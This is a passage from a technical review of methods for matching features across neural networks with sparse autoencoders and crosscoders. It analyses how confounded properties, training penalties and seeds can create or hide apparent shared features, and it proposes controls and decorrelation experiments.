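The benefit of adding cross-reconstruction to Global TopK depends on how the reported averages treat dead latents. If dead latents count as 0, the living ones have an average overlap of 0.95 with both cross-reconstruction and Global TopK, and 0.75 with Global TopK alone, a difference of 0.20. If dead latents are left out, the averages for the living ones are the reported 0.80 and 0.73, a difference of 0.07. If dead latents count as 1, the averages are 0.77 and 0.73, a difference of 0.04. The published scores are not enough to determine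 which difference is right.

### Retrieval, location and probes

Cross-reconstruction does better in a test of retrieval. Given the code of a photograph from one model, one searches all the codes from another model for the most similar, and counts how often it belongs to the same photograph. On Open Images, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues report these success rates:

| Training | CLIP image to DINOv2 | DINOv2 to CLIP image | CLIP image to CLIP text |
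|---|---|---|---|
| Global TopK and cross-reconstruction | 35% | 28% | 3.4% |
| Global TopK alone | 8% | 17% | 1.0% |
| Cross-reconstruction alone | 37% | 30% | 1.1% |
| Neither | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Between the two image models, cross-reconstruction alone does as well as the full method, and it has no leak. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that the cross-reconstruction loss contributes something that forced co-activation does not. The loss makes the activation strengths in one model's code informative about the other model's code for the same photograph. However, a latent for sofas can also be informative about a latent for cats, so retrieval can succeed even when features are confounded. For captions, all versions do worse than CLIP's own activations, which retrieve the right caption for 9.8 per cent of the images.

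Testing which part of an image produces a match can separate some confounds, because a cat and the sofa under it occupy different parts of the picture. Researchers encoded an object's name with CLIP's text encoder, compared the result with DINOv2's code for a photograph, and traced which regions of the photograph contributed to the similarity. They scored each resulting map of regions by dividing the area it shares with the object's true outline by the total area the two cover together.

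The average score was 0.143 with Global TopK and 0.129 without it, compared with 0.157 for the same procedure using CLIP's own image and text activations. All three scores are low, but DINOv2's are notably close to CLIP's given that it never learned from text. A map that highlighted the most prominent object whatever the word would also score above zero. When the researchers tried different words on one photograph of fruit, the maps changed with the word, though less precisely than CLIP's. They make no claim about whether these maps are meaningful. Location also cannot separate an object's shape from its colour.

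Labels are a poor guide to meaning for another reason. The researchers gave each latent the most common label among its 50 top images, provided that at least 30 per cent of them had it. More than 500 latents were labelled "person" and nearly 300 "car", but some of these were active on images that contained neither a person nor a car. Both labels are common in the collection, so many latents with other meanings may have received them by default.

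The researchers used probes to test whether single latents predict labels. For each of 432 labels, they balanced the images with and without the label, took 20 frequently active latents, and measured how well the best one predicted the label by whether it was on or off. They measured this as a loss, where lower is better and guessing gives 0.693.

| Training | CLIP image | CLIP text | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
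| Global TopK and cross-reconstruction | 0.536 | 0.565 | 0.541 |
| Global TopK alone | 0.534 | 0.494 | 0.519 |
| Cross-reconstruction alone | 0.499 | 0.536 | 0.517 |
| Neither | 0.524 | 0.490 | 0.527 |

The full method has the highest label overlap and the worst probe loss for all three models. The differences are small, and Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues warn that they may not reflect how well aligned or interpretable the latents are. Still, we would expect this pattern if some aligned latents blended several properties, as in the earlier calculation where a blend of shape and colour had the lower loss.

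### What GB-SAE's results test

Zhu and Luo evaluated GB-SAE on ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2. The full reconstruction had an average R² of 0.60, and the shared dictionary alone reached 0.54. They compared the shared-dictionary score with the cross-reconstruction scores of USAE (0.20) and SPARC (0.41) and concluded that GB-SAE is substantially better.

The right comparison for GB-SAE's R² of 0.54 is with the other methods' self-reconstruction scores, 0.61 and 0.55, not their cross-reconstruction scores, because GB-SAE rebuilds each model's activation from that model's own code, even when only the shared dictionary contributes. The result shows that one set of directions can reconstruct activations from three models, but it does not measure how well one model's activations predict another's. Even three models with nothing in common could share a dictionary if it had enough latents for each model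 to use its own.

Zhu and Luo used retrieval to compare models. They reconstructed each image from the shared dictionary alone and searched for the same image, or another of the same class, among a different model's reconstructions. The search succeeded up to a hundred times as often as random guessing, but with 50,000 images to choose from, that rate would still mean finding the same image at the first attempt only once in 500 tries. Searching with the randomly projected activations was no better than chance, but that is a weak baseline because each model has its own random projection and nothing has aligned them. After they trained a linear layer for the task, recall rose to between 0.57 and 0.99, depending on the measure.

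They also tested which latents matter for classification. A linear classifier given only the ten most influential shared latents made the same prediction as it did with the full dictionary in 62 to 88 per cent of cases, but in only 26 to 48 per cent when those ten were removed. This shows that the classifier's predictions depend in large part on a few shared latents. The classifier was newly trained on the projected activations, so the test does not show how the original models use the same information.

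In the last experiment, Zhu and Luo applied the shared dictionary to CLIP, which had not been used to train GB-SAE. They froze the encoder, the gates and the shared dictionary. They then replaced the random projection with a linear adapter, added a private dictionary, and trained the adapter and private dictionary on CLIP's activations. The shared dictionary reached an R² of 0.48 to 0.50. The full reconstruction reached 0.83, which is higher than for any of the three original models.

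The adapter could rotate and stretch CLIP's activations to fit the existing directions, so it could map CLIP's strongest signals to whichever dictionary directions reconstructed them best, regardless of what those directions had previously represented. A high R² therefore doesn't establish that a latent for clouds in DINOv2 still responds to clouds in CLIP. Comparing each latent's top images before and after the transfer would test this. Repeating the training with a dictionary of random directions would show how much of the 0.48 the adapter can achieve by itself.

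## Can the training method create or hide shared features?

The adapter that fitted CLIP to GB-SAE's dictionary may have made features look shared when they were not. Training can also split a feature that both models contain, so that each part seems to belong to only one model. The best-documented cases of this come from crosscoders, which compute a single latent code from both models' activations.

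### Old features that looked new

The original crosscoders kept their codes sparse with an L1 penalty. Whenever a latent is active, this penalty charges its strength multiplied by the combined length of its two decoder directions:

μ · f · (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖).

Here μ is the weight of the penalty, f is the latent's strength, and the double bars stand for length. Researchers interpreted a latent whose base direction had shrunk to almost nothing as a concept that chat training had introduced. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* describes two ways the penalty can remove that direction even though the base model has the concept.

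One is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activation and one of length 0.1 to the base model's, the latent's strength is 1, and μ is 0.3. With squared errors, a base direction of length x adds (0.1 − x)² + 0.3x to the loss. Any x above zero raises this sum, so training shrinks the base direction to zero, while the chat direction keeps a length of 0.85. The latent then looks exclusive to the chat model, and the weaker version of the concept becomes part of the base model's reconstruction error.

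The other, latent decoupling, can affect concepts that are equally strong in both models. Leaving out μ, the penalty for a shared latent with strength 2 and two directions of length 1 is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. The penalty for two latents of the same strength, each with a direction of length 1 in only one model, is 2 × 1 + 2 × 1, which is also 4. Both solutions rebuild the same activations, so the loss doesn't favor the shared latent, and the crosscoder may learn separate "chat" and "base" latents for one concept.

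The researchers devised latent scaling to detect these errors. They take the vector that a supposedly new latent adds to the chat model's activation and find the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations. They divide this by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. The ratio is near 0 if only the chat model has the concept and near 1 if both have it equally. For a latent that is simply on or off, if the base model represents the concept at half strength on 80 of the latent's 100 firings, the ratio is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. To distinguish the two mechanisms, the researchers apply the test separately to the base model's reconstruction and to its reconstruction error. Shrinkage leaves the concept in the error, whereas decoupling moves it to other latents in the reconstruction.

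The researchers compared L1 with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps a fixed number of the largest latents across a batch of inputs. BatchTopK doesn't penalise the length of the directions, and a shared latent counts only once towards the fixed number, while two separate latents count as two. The table shows how many latents looked new in the further-trained model, and how many of those had a scaling ratio above 0.6.

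| Model and further training | New with L1 | Of these, false | New with BatchTopK | Of these, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat model, medicine | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, more reasoning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

With L1, between half and nearly all of the latents that looked new were not actually new. BatchTopK removes most of these errors but, like crosscoders generally, still favours shared latents. For instance, a latent that lowers each model's error by 0.6 is chosen over one that lowers a single model's error by 1.0. Letting each model select its latents separately made more latents look specific to the chat model, but more of them were also decoupled. The researchers concluded that the bias towards sharing helps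 to avoid false differences. The bias may also hide real ones. In the medical comparison, no BatchTopK latent looked new by the length of its directions, but 13 had scaling ratios below 0.2.

The L1 crosscoder for Gemma also contained 109 pairs of a "chat" and a "base" latent whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. Some of these pairs are one concept split into two latents. But in about 60 per cent of the pairs, the two latents were strongly active mostly on different inputs. Both models seem to have the same direction but use it in different contexts, so latents with matching directions don't necessarily activate together.

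Latent scaling works because the chat model began as a copy of the base model, so researchers can test a direction from one model in the other. DINOv2 and CLIP don't share a space in this way, so researchers would have to fit a new direction for the latent in the target model. A latent for a confounded property would then also score well.

Cross-reconstruction can also leave one concept in two latents. Suppose model A's encoder uses latent 5 for circles, model B's uses latent 9, and both decoders have the correct circle direction at both positions. Every reconstruction is then accurate and each code needs only one latent for circles, even though the two codes use different ones. SPARC's loss allows this if the dictionary has enough latents. Global TopK discourages it because both latents would need places in the common selection. This may partly explain why, with cross-reconstruction alone,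 only 44 per cent of SPARC's latents were active in all three models.

### One concept with two directions

CLIP and similar vision-language models place images and captions in a common space, as vectors called embeddings. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) found that when an autoencoder was trained on both kinds of embedding, nearly all of its heavily used latents were active mainly on images or mainly on text. Few were active to a similar degree on both, as a single latent for photographs of baseball and captions about it might be.

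They attribute part of this split to the rule that keeps only the largest latents. For example, a latent might need an output of 1.0 to be selected, but typically output 1.1 for baseball captions and 0.9 for baseball photographs. The threshold would then make it active only on text, even though its direction barely distinguishes text from images.

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, give a reason unrelated to thresholds. They treat an image embedding as a sum of concept directions φ₁, φ₂ and so on, each multiplied by the strength of its concept. The caption's embedding has the same strengths but its own directions ψ₁, ψ₂ and so on. All directions have length 1. The question is what happens if a concept's two directions differ.

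The researchers trained one autoencoder on image embeddings and another on text embeddings, then correlated the two sets of latents across image-caption pairs. In CLIP, an image latent and a text latent that responded to baseball had a correlation of 0.67, but the cosine distance between their decoder directions was 0.42. Cosine distance is one minus cosine similarity, so the directions were about 55 degrees apart. A pair that responded to policemen had a distance of 0.50. Even among pairs with correlations of 0.8 or more, the distances did not cluster near zero. The same was true in four families of models in two sizes.

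If a concept has direction φ in the image embeddings and a different direction ψ in the caption embeddings, training an autoencoder only to reconstruct them favours two latents. Lee and colleagues prove that giving every direction its own latent minimises the loss to leading order for an autoencoder that has at least two latents per concept and activates one at a time, in the limit where each concept is very rare. Hardly any embedding then contains more than one concept, so a latent exactly along φ reconstructs the image embedding without error, and another along ψ does the same for the caption. A single latent would have to point somewhere in between and would reconstruct neither exactly. The loss doesn't reward the two latents for belonging to the same concept.

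With fewer latents, some directions have to share a latent. According to the accompanying theorem, the best grouping puts together directions that one line can approximate well, regardless of what they represent. For two equally important directions with cosine similarity ρ, the best single latent leaves a total error of 1 − ρ, their cosine distance. Merging the two baseball directions would therefore leave an error of 0.42. If the text direction for "stadium" had a similarity of 0.7 with the image direction for baseball, merging those two would leave an error of only 0.30. The autoencoder would then learn a latent for baseball photographs and stadium captions, which a researcher could easily mistake for a shared concept.

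### What it costs to force one latent

Some methods add a loss term that encourages using the same latents for images and captions. Lee and colleagues analysed two such terms, each weighted by λ, for a single concept with two directions.

The group-sparse loss charges less for one latent that is active in both codes than for two latents that are active in one code each. If the concept is either present at strength 1 or absent, the best solution changes at two values of λ:

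λ* = (1 − ρ) / (2 − √(1 + ρ)) and λ** = √(1 + ρ).

For the baseball directions, with ρ = 0.58, these are 0.57 and 1.26. Below 0.57, the autoencoder keeps two latents. From 0.57 to 1.26, it uses one latent that points halfway between the two directions. Above 1.26, the penalty outweighs the benefit of reconstructing anything, and neither input activates a latent.

The other term, which Dhimoïla and colleagues introduced, rewards the overlap between the two codes. Here there is one change, at

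λ* = 2(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ),

or 0.53 for baseball. With either method, the merged latent leaves (1 − ρ)/2 of each embedding's squared length unexplained, which is 21 per cent in this example.

These calculations take for granted that the two directions belong to one concept. The overlap term itself depends only on how often the two latents are active together. Suppose that φ stands for circles in images, that ψ stands for "red" in captions, and that each is present in half of the pairs. If q is the share of circle images whose captions mention red, the reward for merging shrinks by the factor q, and the threshold becomes

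λ* = 2(1 − ρ) / (q(1 + ρ)).

With the same ρ and q = 0.95, the threshold rises from 0.53 to 0.56. Any weight above 0.56 would merge the confounded pair along with the genuine one. If shape and colour were unrelated, q would be 0.5 and the threshold 1.06, so a weight above 1.06 would still merge two common features merely because both are common. For features present in 1 per cent of pairs, chance overlap would be too rare to cause a merge at any reasonable weight.

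Lee and colleagues avoid the added terms by training separate autoencoders for images and text, then pairing the latents to maximise total correlation. On CLIP embeddings, the resulting codes retrieved the correct caption first for 16.0 per cent of images, compared with 6.1 per cent for a shared autoencoder, 4.7 per cent with the overlap term and 7.1 per cent with the group-sparse loss. Reconstruction was also slightly better than with any of the shared autoencoders. Photograph classification was slightly better with the group-sparse loss, at 26.6 per cent against 25.1 per cent for the separate autoencoders.

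The method still relies on co-activation to indicate shared meaning, both to match the latents and to establish that one concept can have two directions. If the text latent in the baseball example actually stood for bats or stadiums, it would also be active on many of the same pairs, and a different direction would not be surprising. The distance of 0.42 is therefore what one would expect from either one concept with two directions or two confounded concepts. Requiring a higher correlation excludes loosely related latents but not closely confounded ones. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that co-activation may indicate shared meaning less accurately when the pairs are noisy or weakly aligned.

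They also prove that if images and their captions have different embeddings, at least one concept must have two directions. The proof assumes that an image and its caption contain the same concepts at the same strengths. Real captions leave out most of what a photograph shows, so their embeddings could differ even if every shared concept had one direction.

### Equal energy and the Bridge Score

*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) bases its overlap term on the Iso-Energy Assumption, which is that a truly shared concept has the same energy in images as in text. A latent's energy is its average squared activation.

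Equal energy is weak evidence that two latents share a concept. In the set of 1,000 images, the circle latent and the red latent are each active on 500, so they have identical energy despite representing different concepts. A shared concept can also violate the equal-energy assumption. If 40 per cent of photographs show the sky but only 5 per cent of captions mention it, a perfect sky latent has eight times as much energy in images as in captions. The overlap term requires more than equal energy because it compares the two codes pair by pair, but it adds only a reward for co-activation.

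Dhimoïla and colleagues tested whether this reward creates spurious shared latents. They generated artificial embeddings from known directions and compared an ordinary autoencoder with one trained with the reward. When the two directions of a shared concept differed, both autoencoders recovered the true directions equally well, and about 82 per cent of the latents' usage matched the truth. When the directions were identical, which is the case the reward was designed for, the ordinary autoencoder reached 29 per cent and the aligned one 52. But the theory behind the test assumes that concepts occur independently of one another. If the artificial data were generated that way too, they contained no confounded concepts for the reward to merge.

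In these experiments, the researchers used a small weight, about 0.0001, which was the largest value that barely affected reconstruction. They warn that a large weight can produce degenerate features. This broadly agrees with Lee and colleagues' analysis, although the two studies scale their codes differently.

In six real vision-language models, latents active on both images and captions accounted for more of the match between them when the aligned autoencoder was used. In the smaller CLIP model, the ratio of their contribution to that of single-modality latents rose from 0.33 to 4.2. The paper describes an increase of more than an order of magnitude across models, but its table shows this only for that model. The other five ratios rose by factors of 1.6 to 3.9. Some increase is also built in, because the ratio measures co-activation on image-caption pairs and the aligned autoencoder is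 trained to increase it. Deleting the single-modality latents is a less circular test. In the smaller CLIP model, this lowered retrieval by 0.22 with the ordinary autoencoder and by 0.13 with the aligned one, so the aligned autoencoder's remaining latents carried more of the information needed for retrieval.

Papadimitriou and colleagues left the split latents as they were and looked for links between them. Their Bridge Score for an image latent i and a text latent j is

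B = (average of zᵢ × zⱼ over image-caption pairs) × (similarity of their decoder directions).

If the average product of two latents' strengths is 0.5 and the similarity of their directions is 0.58, their score is 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.29. The score is zero if the latents are active together but have perpendicular directions, or if they point the same way but are never active together. Because the score uses the raw product of strengths instead of a correlation, latents that are active often and strongly tend to score higher.

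In a model such as CLIP, similarity of direction is only partly independent of co-activation as evidence. CLIP's training increases the similarity between an image's embedding and its caption's. In Lee and colleagues' notation, the average of that similarity is the sum, over every image direction φᵢ and text direction ψⱼ, of the similarity between the two directions times the average product of their activations, zᵢ × zⱼ. If concepts are rare and independent, only the terms for matching concepts matter. If circles nearly always come with the word "red", the term for the circle direction and the red direction is almost as large, so training can also increase the average similarity by moving those two directions together. A confound in CLIP's training data can therefore raise both factors of the Bridge Score.

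### How stable the latents are

The random seed that sets an autoencoder's initial weights also affects which latents it learns. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained autoencoders on the same embeddings with five seeds. Pairing the decoder directions of two runs as in the USAE comparison gave an average cosine similarity of 0.16 over all 4,096 latents. The 512 latents with the highest average activation accounted for 99 per cent of total activation, and their average similarity was 0.92.

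So only the frequently used latents are largely reproducible. The figures are hard to reconcile, though. If 512 latents average 0.92 and all 4,096 average 0.16, the other 3,584 must average about 0.05. Even random directions in a space of a thousand dimensions would average roughly 0.1 when optimally paired, so the 0.92 and 0.16 may come from different calculations.

This instability limits what we can conclude from a missing match, including the many between USAE and separately trained autoencoders. A rare latent that matches across two models in one run may also have no counterpart in another run.

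### What untrained networks have in common

Two networks can predict each other's activations before either has learned anything. Imagine that an image consists of two numbers, its redness r and its roundness c. Model A has random weights and computes (r + c, r − c). Model B, with other random weights, computes (2r + c, r + 3c). If A's activation is (a₁, a₂), B's is exactly

(1.5a₁ + 0.5a₂, 2a₁ − a₂),

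so a linear prediction has an R² of 1. Real networks are not linear and may discard information, but their early layers in particular can preserve much of the input. An autoencoder trained on such activations can also find latents with consistent top images, if the images already form groups in their pixels.

A trained network may have a lower overall R² than an untrained one, because training can remove information that its task doesn't need. Overall R² is therefore a poor way to compare trained and untrained networks. A more useful test is whether a particular latent, such as one for circles, appears only after training. If it also appears in untrained networks, both models may well carry the same information, but the shared latent is no evidence that they learned the same concept.

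### Four controls

Each control addresses a different way in which a match between two models can mislead.

| Control | Procedure | False conclusion that it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled pairs | Pair each source activation with the target's activation for another input, then repeat the training and the scoring | Two features correspond, when the method would have produced a match between any two sets of activations |
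| Untrained networks | Repeat the procedure on the same architectures with random weights | Learning gave both models the feature, when the inputs and architecture were enough |
| Several seeds | Retrain the autoencoders, and also compare runs on one model with each other | A feature is shared, or absent from one model, when the result depends on the starting weights |
| Source-only codes | Let only the source model determine which latents are active and how strongly | The source contains information that the target in fact supplied |

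Measuring how much apparent sharing the method creates by itself requires retraining on shuffled pairs, because shuffling after training, as in the permutation tests for similarity scores, only shows whether a finished code predicts a particular input. Global TopK, for example, would make two models select the same latents even for a photograph and the wrong caption. Lee and colleagues' pairing procedure gives every active latent a partner, however low the correlation, so the correlations it achieves on shuffled pairs would indicate which partners to disregard.

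The agreement between two autoencoders trained on the same model with different seeds provides a benchmark. If 35 per cent of directions match between seeds and 30 per cent match between models, most of the mismatch could come from the autoencoders. Some methods must be changed to compute codes from the source model alone. A crosscoder, for example, always takes input from both models, so one would have to train a new encoder that receives only the source's activation.

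A confounded pair can pass all four tests. In the earlier calculation, a code for shape predicted colour without any input from the target. Shuffling the pairs destroys the prediction. Since the two latents are common and strong, they should reappear with every seed. And if one model learned its shape feature and the other its colour feature during training, untrained networks will lack both.

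## Does the agreement survive when properties that usually occur together are separated?

Changing the images can expose a confounded pair that passes all four controls. A researcher trains the shared code on ordinary data, freezes the encoders and decoders, and measures cross-reconstruction on images in which the two properties vary independently.

### What happens to the frozen predictor

In the earlier calculation, the best decoder predicted model B's colour activation from model A's shape code with an R² of 0.81, because nearly all the images were red circles or blue squares. Now keep that decoder and give both models 250 images of each shape-colour combination. The squared error is still 0.0025 for a red circle or a blue square and 0.9025 for a blue circle or a red square, but there are now 500 exceptions instead of 50. The errors add up to 452.5, while guessing the mean would give 250,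 so

R² = 1 − 452.5/250 = −0.81.

The predictor does worse than guessing because it makes confident predictions from a property that is no longer related to the target. If B is instead the circle detector that makes random errors on 5 per cent of images, R² stays at 0.81.

For two single features, the result depends only on their correlation ρ in the training images and their correlation r in the test images, as long as each property is equally common in both sets:

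R² = 2ρr − ρ².

With ρ = 0.9, R² reaches zero when r is 0.45, so halving the correlation would be enough to reveal the mismatch between the pair. Intermediate results are also informative. For example, the half-shape, half-colour latent from the earlier calculation would predict B with an R² of 0.95 on the ordinary images and 0.5 on the independent ones.

The decoder has to stay frozen so that the test measures which information the decoder used. A refitted decoder might read colour from another latent that the original did not use, so refitting would instead measure what information the code contains.

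A negative R² can also have a harmless cause. If both latents follow circles perfectly, but the new images are dimmer and B's activation for a circle drops from 1 to 0.4, R² falls to −3.5, even though the correlation between prediction and activation is still 1. That correlation is therefore worth reporting as well, since it drops from 0.9 to zero for the confounded pair.

The test may not require new images. The original set contains 25 blue circles and 25 red squares. Weighting each of them by ten, and each ordinary image by about half, gives the same −0.81, though the estimate then depends heavily on those 50 images. Reweighting photographs this way requires labels for both properties. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues evaluated SPARC on a collection with such labels, so they could rescore a cat latent on images of cats without sofas and sofas without cats.

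### An experiment with a known answer

With ready-made models such as DINOv2 and CLIP, nobody knows in advance which latents really share a property. Networks trained for the purpose would provide known cases. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, created suitable images. They drew ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours, with 100 versions of each combination at varying positions and angles. They could make two properties independent or tie them together, for instance by colouring 90 per cent of triangles red, 90 per cent of trapezoids orange, and so on. They then trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 networks to name the shape, texture or colour.

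Hermann and Lampinen studied these networks with linear decoders and a distance-based similarity score, not with cross-reconstruction. The following experiment is a proposal that adds it:

1. Train two networks on shape labels from different random starts, and a third on colour labels, using images in which the properties are independent.
2. Train cross-reconstruction between the networks on images in which shape and colour match 90 per cent of the time.
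3. Freeze everything, compute each code from the source network alone, and measure R² on images in which shape and colour are independent again.

The properties of the images in step 1 must vary independently, because otherwise a network trained on shape labels could learn colour instead. Hermann and Lampinen found that networks mainly learned colour when shape and colour predicted the label equally well. In some layers, shape was harder to decode than before training.

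If each network represented only its own property, as ten equally distinct classes, the shape network's representation would predict the colour network's with an R² of 0.79 on the matched images and −0.79 on the independent ones. But networks also encode properties they were not trained on. A linear decoder could read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, and shape and texture better than chance. Training on one property weakened the others but did not erase them. A shape network therefore probably still encodes colour, which could help predict the colour network's representation. R² would then stay high on the independent images, and this would be justified because both networks do represent colour.

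One remedy is to add a shape network that only ever receives greyscale images, with brightness made equal across colours. It can't encode colour at all. The two views of the training objective then make different predictions:

| Source and target | If the objective favours shared meaning | If it rewards any correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Shape network to second shape network | High R² on both sets | High R² on both sets |
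| Greyscale shape network to colour network | R² near 0 on both sets | R² of up to 0.79 on matched images, negative on independent ones |
| Ordinary shape network to colour network | High R² on both sets, using the remaining colour information | High R² on matched images, much lower on independent ones |

The conditional-average result already implies the entries in the right-hand column for the greyscale network. An R² near zero on the matched images would mean that sparse training has an effect that the calculation omits.

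The outcome for the ordinary shape network is harder to predict because its code can predict colour from the remaining colour information or use shape as a proxy. At a match of 90 per cent, the proxy explains 79 per cent of the variance, so a colour latent could add at most 21 per cent. At a match of 50 per cent, the proxy explains only 20 per cent, and a colour latent could add up to 80 per cent. Repeating the experiment at several levels would show at which match training switches from the proxy to the shared property. The switch may happen only at a low match if colour is faintly encoded and few latents can be active. Hermann and Lampinen found a similar effect in an ordinary classifier, which relied more on an easy feature that was right 80 per cent of the time than on a harder one that was right 90 per cent.

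In their experiments, two networks trained on shape had a similarity score of 0.62, no higher than that of two untrained networks, and two trained on texture had a score of 0.41. The shape-to-colour score should therefore be compared with the score between the two shape networks, not with a perfect 1. In another experiment, a network that output both an easy and a hard feature closely resembled one that had learned only the easy feature. An R² for the whole activation could hide a failure in the same way, so it would be better to test individual latents too.

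Other properties could replace shape and colour. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) uses a simpler set of ten colours, textures and shapes, and adds scenes with features that depend on relations between objects.

### Correcting the score instead

The regression-based correction of CKA mentioned earlier takes less work than making new images. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) subtracts the best-fitting multiple of the images' pixel similarities from the similarities between their representations in each network.

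One illustration used 20 small photographs and two networks made random by adding noise to their weights. The first layers of these networks had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and a further-trained version of it. After the correction, the trained pair correctly scored higher, at 0.72 compared with 0.43 for the random pair.

Cui and colleagues also tested whether the scores could tell 50 pairs of trained networks from pairs of random ones. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, corrected CKA identified all 50 trained pairs, while ordinary CKA identified none or 28 per cent, depending on how the researchers had made the random networks. From the fifth block on, corrected CKA identified at most 4 per cent. They suggest that the trained networks, which had learned from different image collections, may differ in those layers. They also acknowledge that the input's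 effect may not be additive there, in which case it couldn't be subtracted cleanly.

This makes the method less useful for latents that stand for whole objects, which researchers usually look for in late layers. The method also can't show how B responds to a blue circle if no image contains one.

### Searching for images that separate two models

The decorrelation test requires naming the confound, and some confounds are easy to miss. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, point out that owners photograph their pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. A network could therefore tell pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image. They search for images on which two classifiers disagree to reveal such differences.

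The score for an image that A should classify as a 7 and B as a 3 is the smallest of four numbers: A's probability for a 7, one minus A's probability for a 3, B's probability for a 3, and one minus B's probability for a 7. If A gives 0.9 to a 7 and 0.1 to a 3, and B gives 0.8 to a 3 and 0.3 to a 7, the score is the smallest of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which is 0.7. The search starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the score. Golan and colleagues required a score of at least 0.75.

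They applied this to nine classifiers of handwritten digits, and 30 people then rated which digits they saw in 720 of the resulting images and 100 ordinary ones. When the search looked for images on which two standard classifiers disagreed, the results usually looked meaningless to people, although each classifier confidently detected a digit. Across all the images, a model that learns what each digit looks like, rather than only how to tell the digits apart, best predicted people's answers. On the ordinary digits alone, however, the standard classifiers predicted people's answers better, so a ranking based on those digits would have been misleading about the other images.

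The same kind of search could look for images that make a latent strongly active in A's code but inactive in B's. For the latent that means "circle" in A and "red" in B, the search could find a blue circle without anyone having thought of colour. Finding no such image would be weaker evidence that the meanings match, because the search can also get stuck.

Another approach tests whether input changes that barely affect one model's activations also barely affect the other's. In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) start with a photograph and an image of random noise. They adjust the noise until the first model's activation for it nearly matches its activation for the photograph. They repeat this for 1,000 photographs, feed the photographs and the adjusted images to the second model, and compute CKA between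 its two sets of activations.

For model A, which encodes only shape, the twin of a red circle could be a circle of any colour. If half the twins were red and half blue, regardless of the original's colour, B's activations for the twins would be unrelated to its activations for the originals, and the score would be about zero. Ordinary CKA between A and B on the original images would be 0.81.

Nanda and colleagues compared pairs of networks of the same type, trained on the same images from different random starts. Some had standard training and others had adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause errors.

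| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CKA | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| CKA on twins, in the two directions | 0.61 and 0.56 | 0.93 and 0.94 |
| Twins that both networks put in the same class | 52% and 35% | 89% and 90% |

Ordinary CKA is slightly higher for the pair that agrees much less on the twins. Nanda and colleagues give a general reason why no score computed from a fixed set of activations could reveal this difference. Ignoring a property means responding the same way when it changes, and data collected without changing the property can't establish that.

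Neuroscientists use a similar procedure to compare networks with people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) call the synthesised inputs model metamers in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They accepted a metamer only if its activation matched the original input's far better than chance and the network put both inputs in the same class. People then sorted metamers from ten vision networks into 16 categories. They recognised most metamers from early layers, but their accuracy was close to chance for the last layers. This happened even though four of the first five networks tested ranked in the top eleven on a benchmark for predicting brain responses.

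Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on other networks. The other networks generally could not recognise late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet-50, and across networks and layers, metamers that people recognised poorly were also hard for other networks to recognise. Each network therefore seems to ignore some changes that hardly any other network ignores. Reliance on texture instead of shape does not explain the result, because metamers from networks trained to rely less on texture were just as hard for people to recognise.

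Some later methods choose their images more carefully. *MAME* uses people's feedback to guide the search for metamers. Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, compare several models at once while staying close to a real photograph. They look for two small distortions of the photograph, ε₁ and ε₂, that maximise the variance across models of

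log(d(ε₁)/d(ε₂)),

where d is how far a model's activation moves under a distortion. If making an object rounder moves A's activation by 4 and making it redder moves it by 1, while the figures for B are 1 and 4, the ratios are 4 and 0.25. Two models that both followed shape would have similar ratios. In a test on four models of early vision, random distortions gave similar ratios for all four, while the optimised pair separated them clearly.

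### One image per model for the same latent

The USAE team already synthesises images for shared latents. Their method, coordinated activation maximisation, takes one latent and searches separately for each model for the image x that maximises

zₖ(x) − λR(x).

Here zₖ(x) is the strength of latent k in that model's code, R is a penalty on unnatural images, and λ is its weight. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* shows the resulting images for DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT side by side. The images were recognisable for all three models for latents such as curves, crosses and keypads, although DINOv2's simpler patterns were larger. One latent responded to brown grass in photographs, but for some models the synthesised images also contained birds. Grass and birds often occur together, so this latent is a good candidate for a decorrelation test.

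The images are compared by eye. An obvious further check would be to feed the image made for each model to the other two and measure the same latent, but the paper's main text does not report this. Including each model's response to its own image, three models would give nine values per latent. Each value could be expressed as a fraction of the latent's strength on the photographs that activate it most, with images made for other latents as a baseline.

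If the latent follows circles in A and red in B, A's image would be a circle of arbitrary colour, and B's latent would respond only if the circle were red. B's image might be a red patch with no particular shape, which would not activate A's latent. If the latent followed circles in both models, it should respond to both images in each model.

The penalty on unnatural images could undermine this check. If most circles in natural images are red, a strong penalty would make A's circle red too, and B's latent would respond. USAE's constraint fixes the strength of the coarse and fine patterns in an image and lets the search adjust only their positions. This constraint is probably too weak to tie a colour to a shape. Feather and colleagues left out such constraints when making metamers, because the constraints can hide how far a model's images depart from anything people recognise. But without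 them an image may look like noise, which makes a failure harder to interpret.

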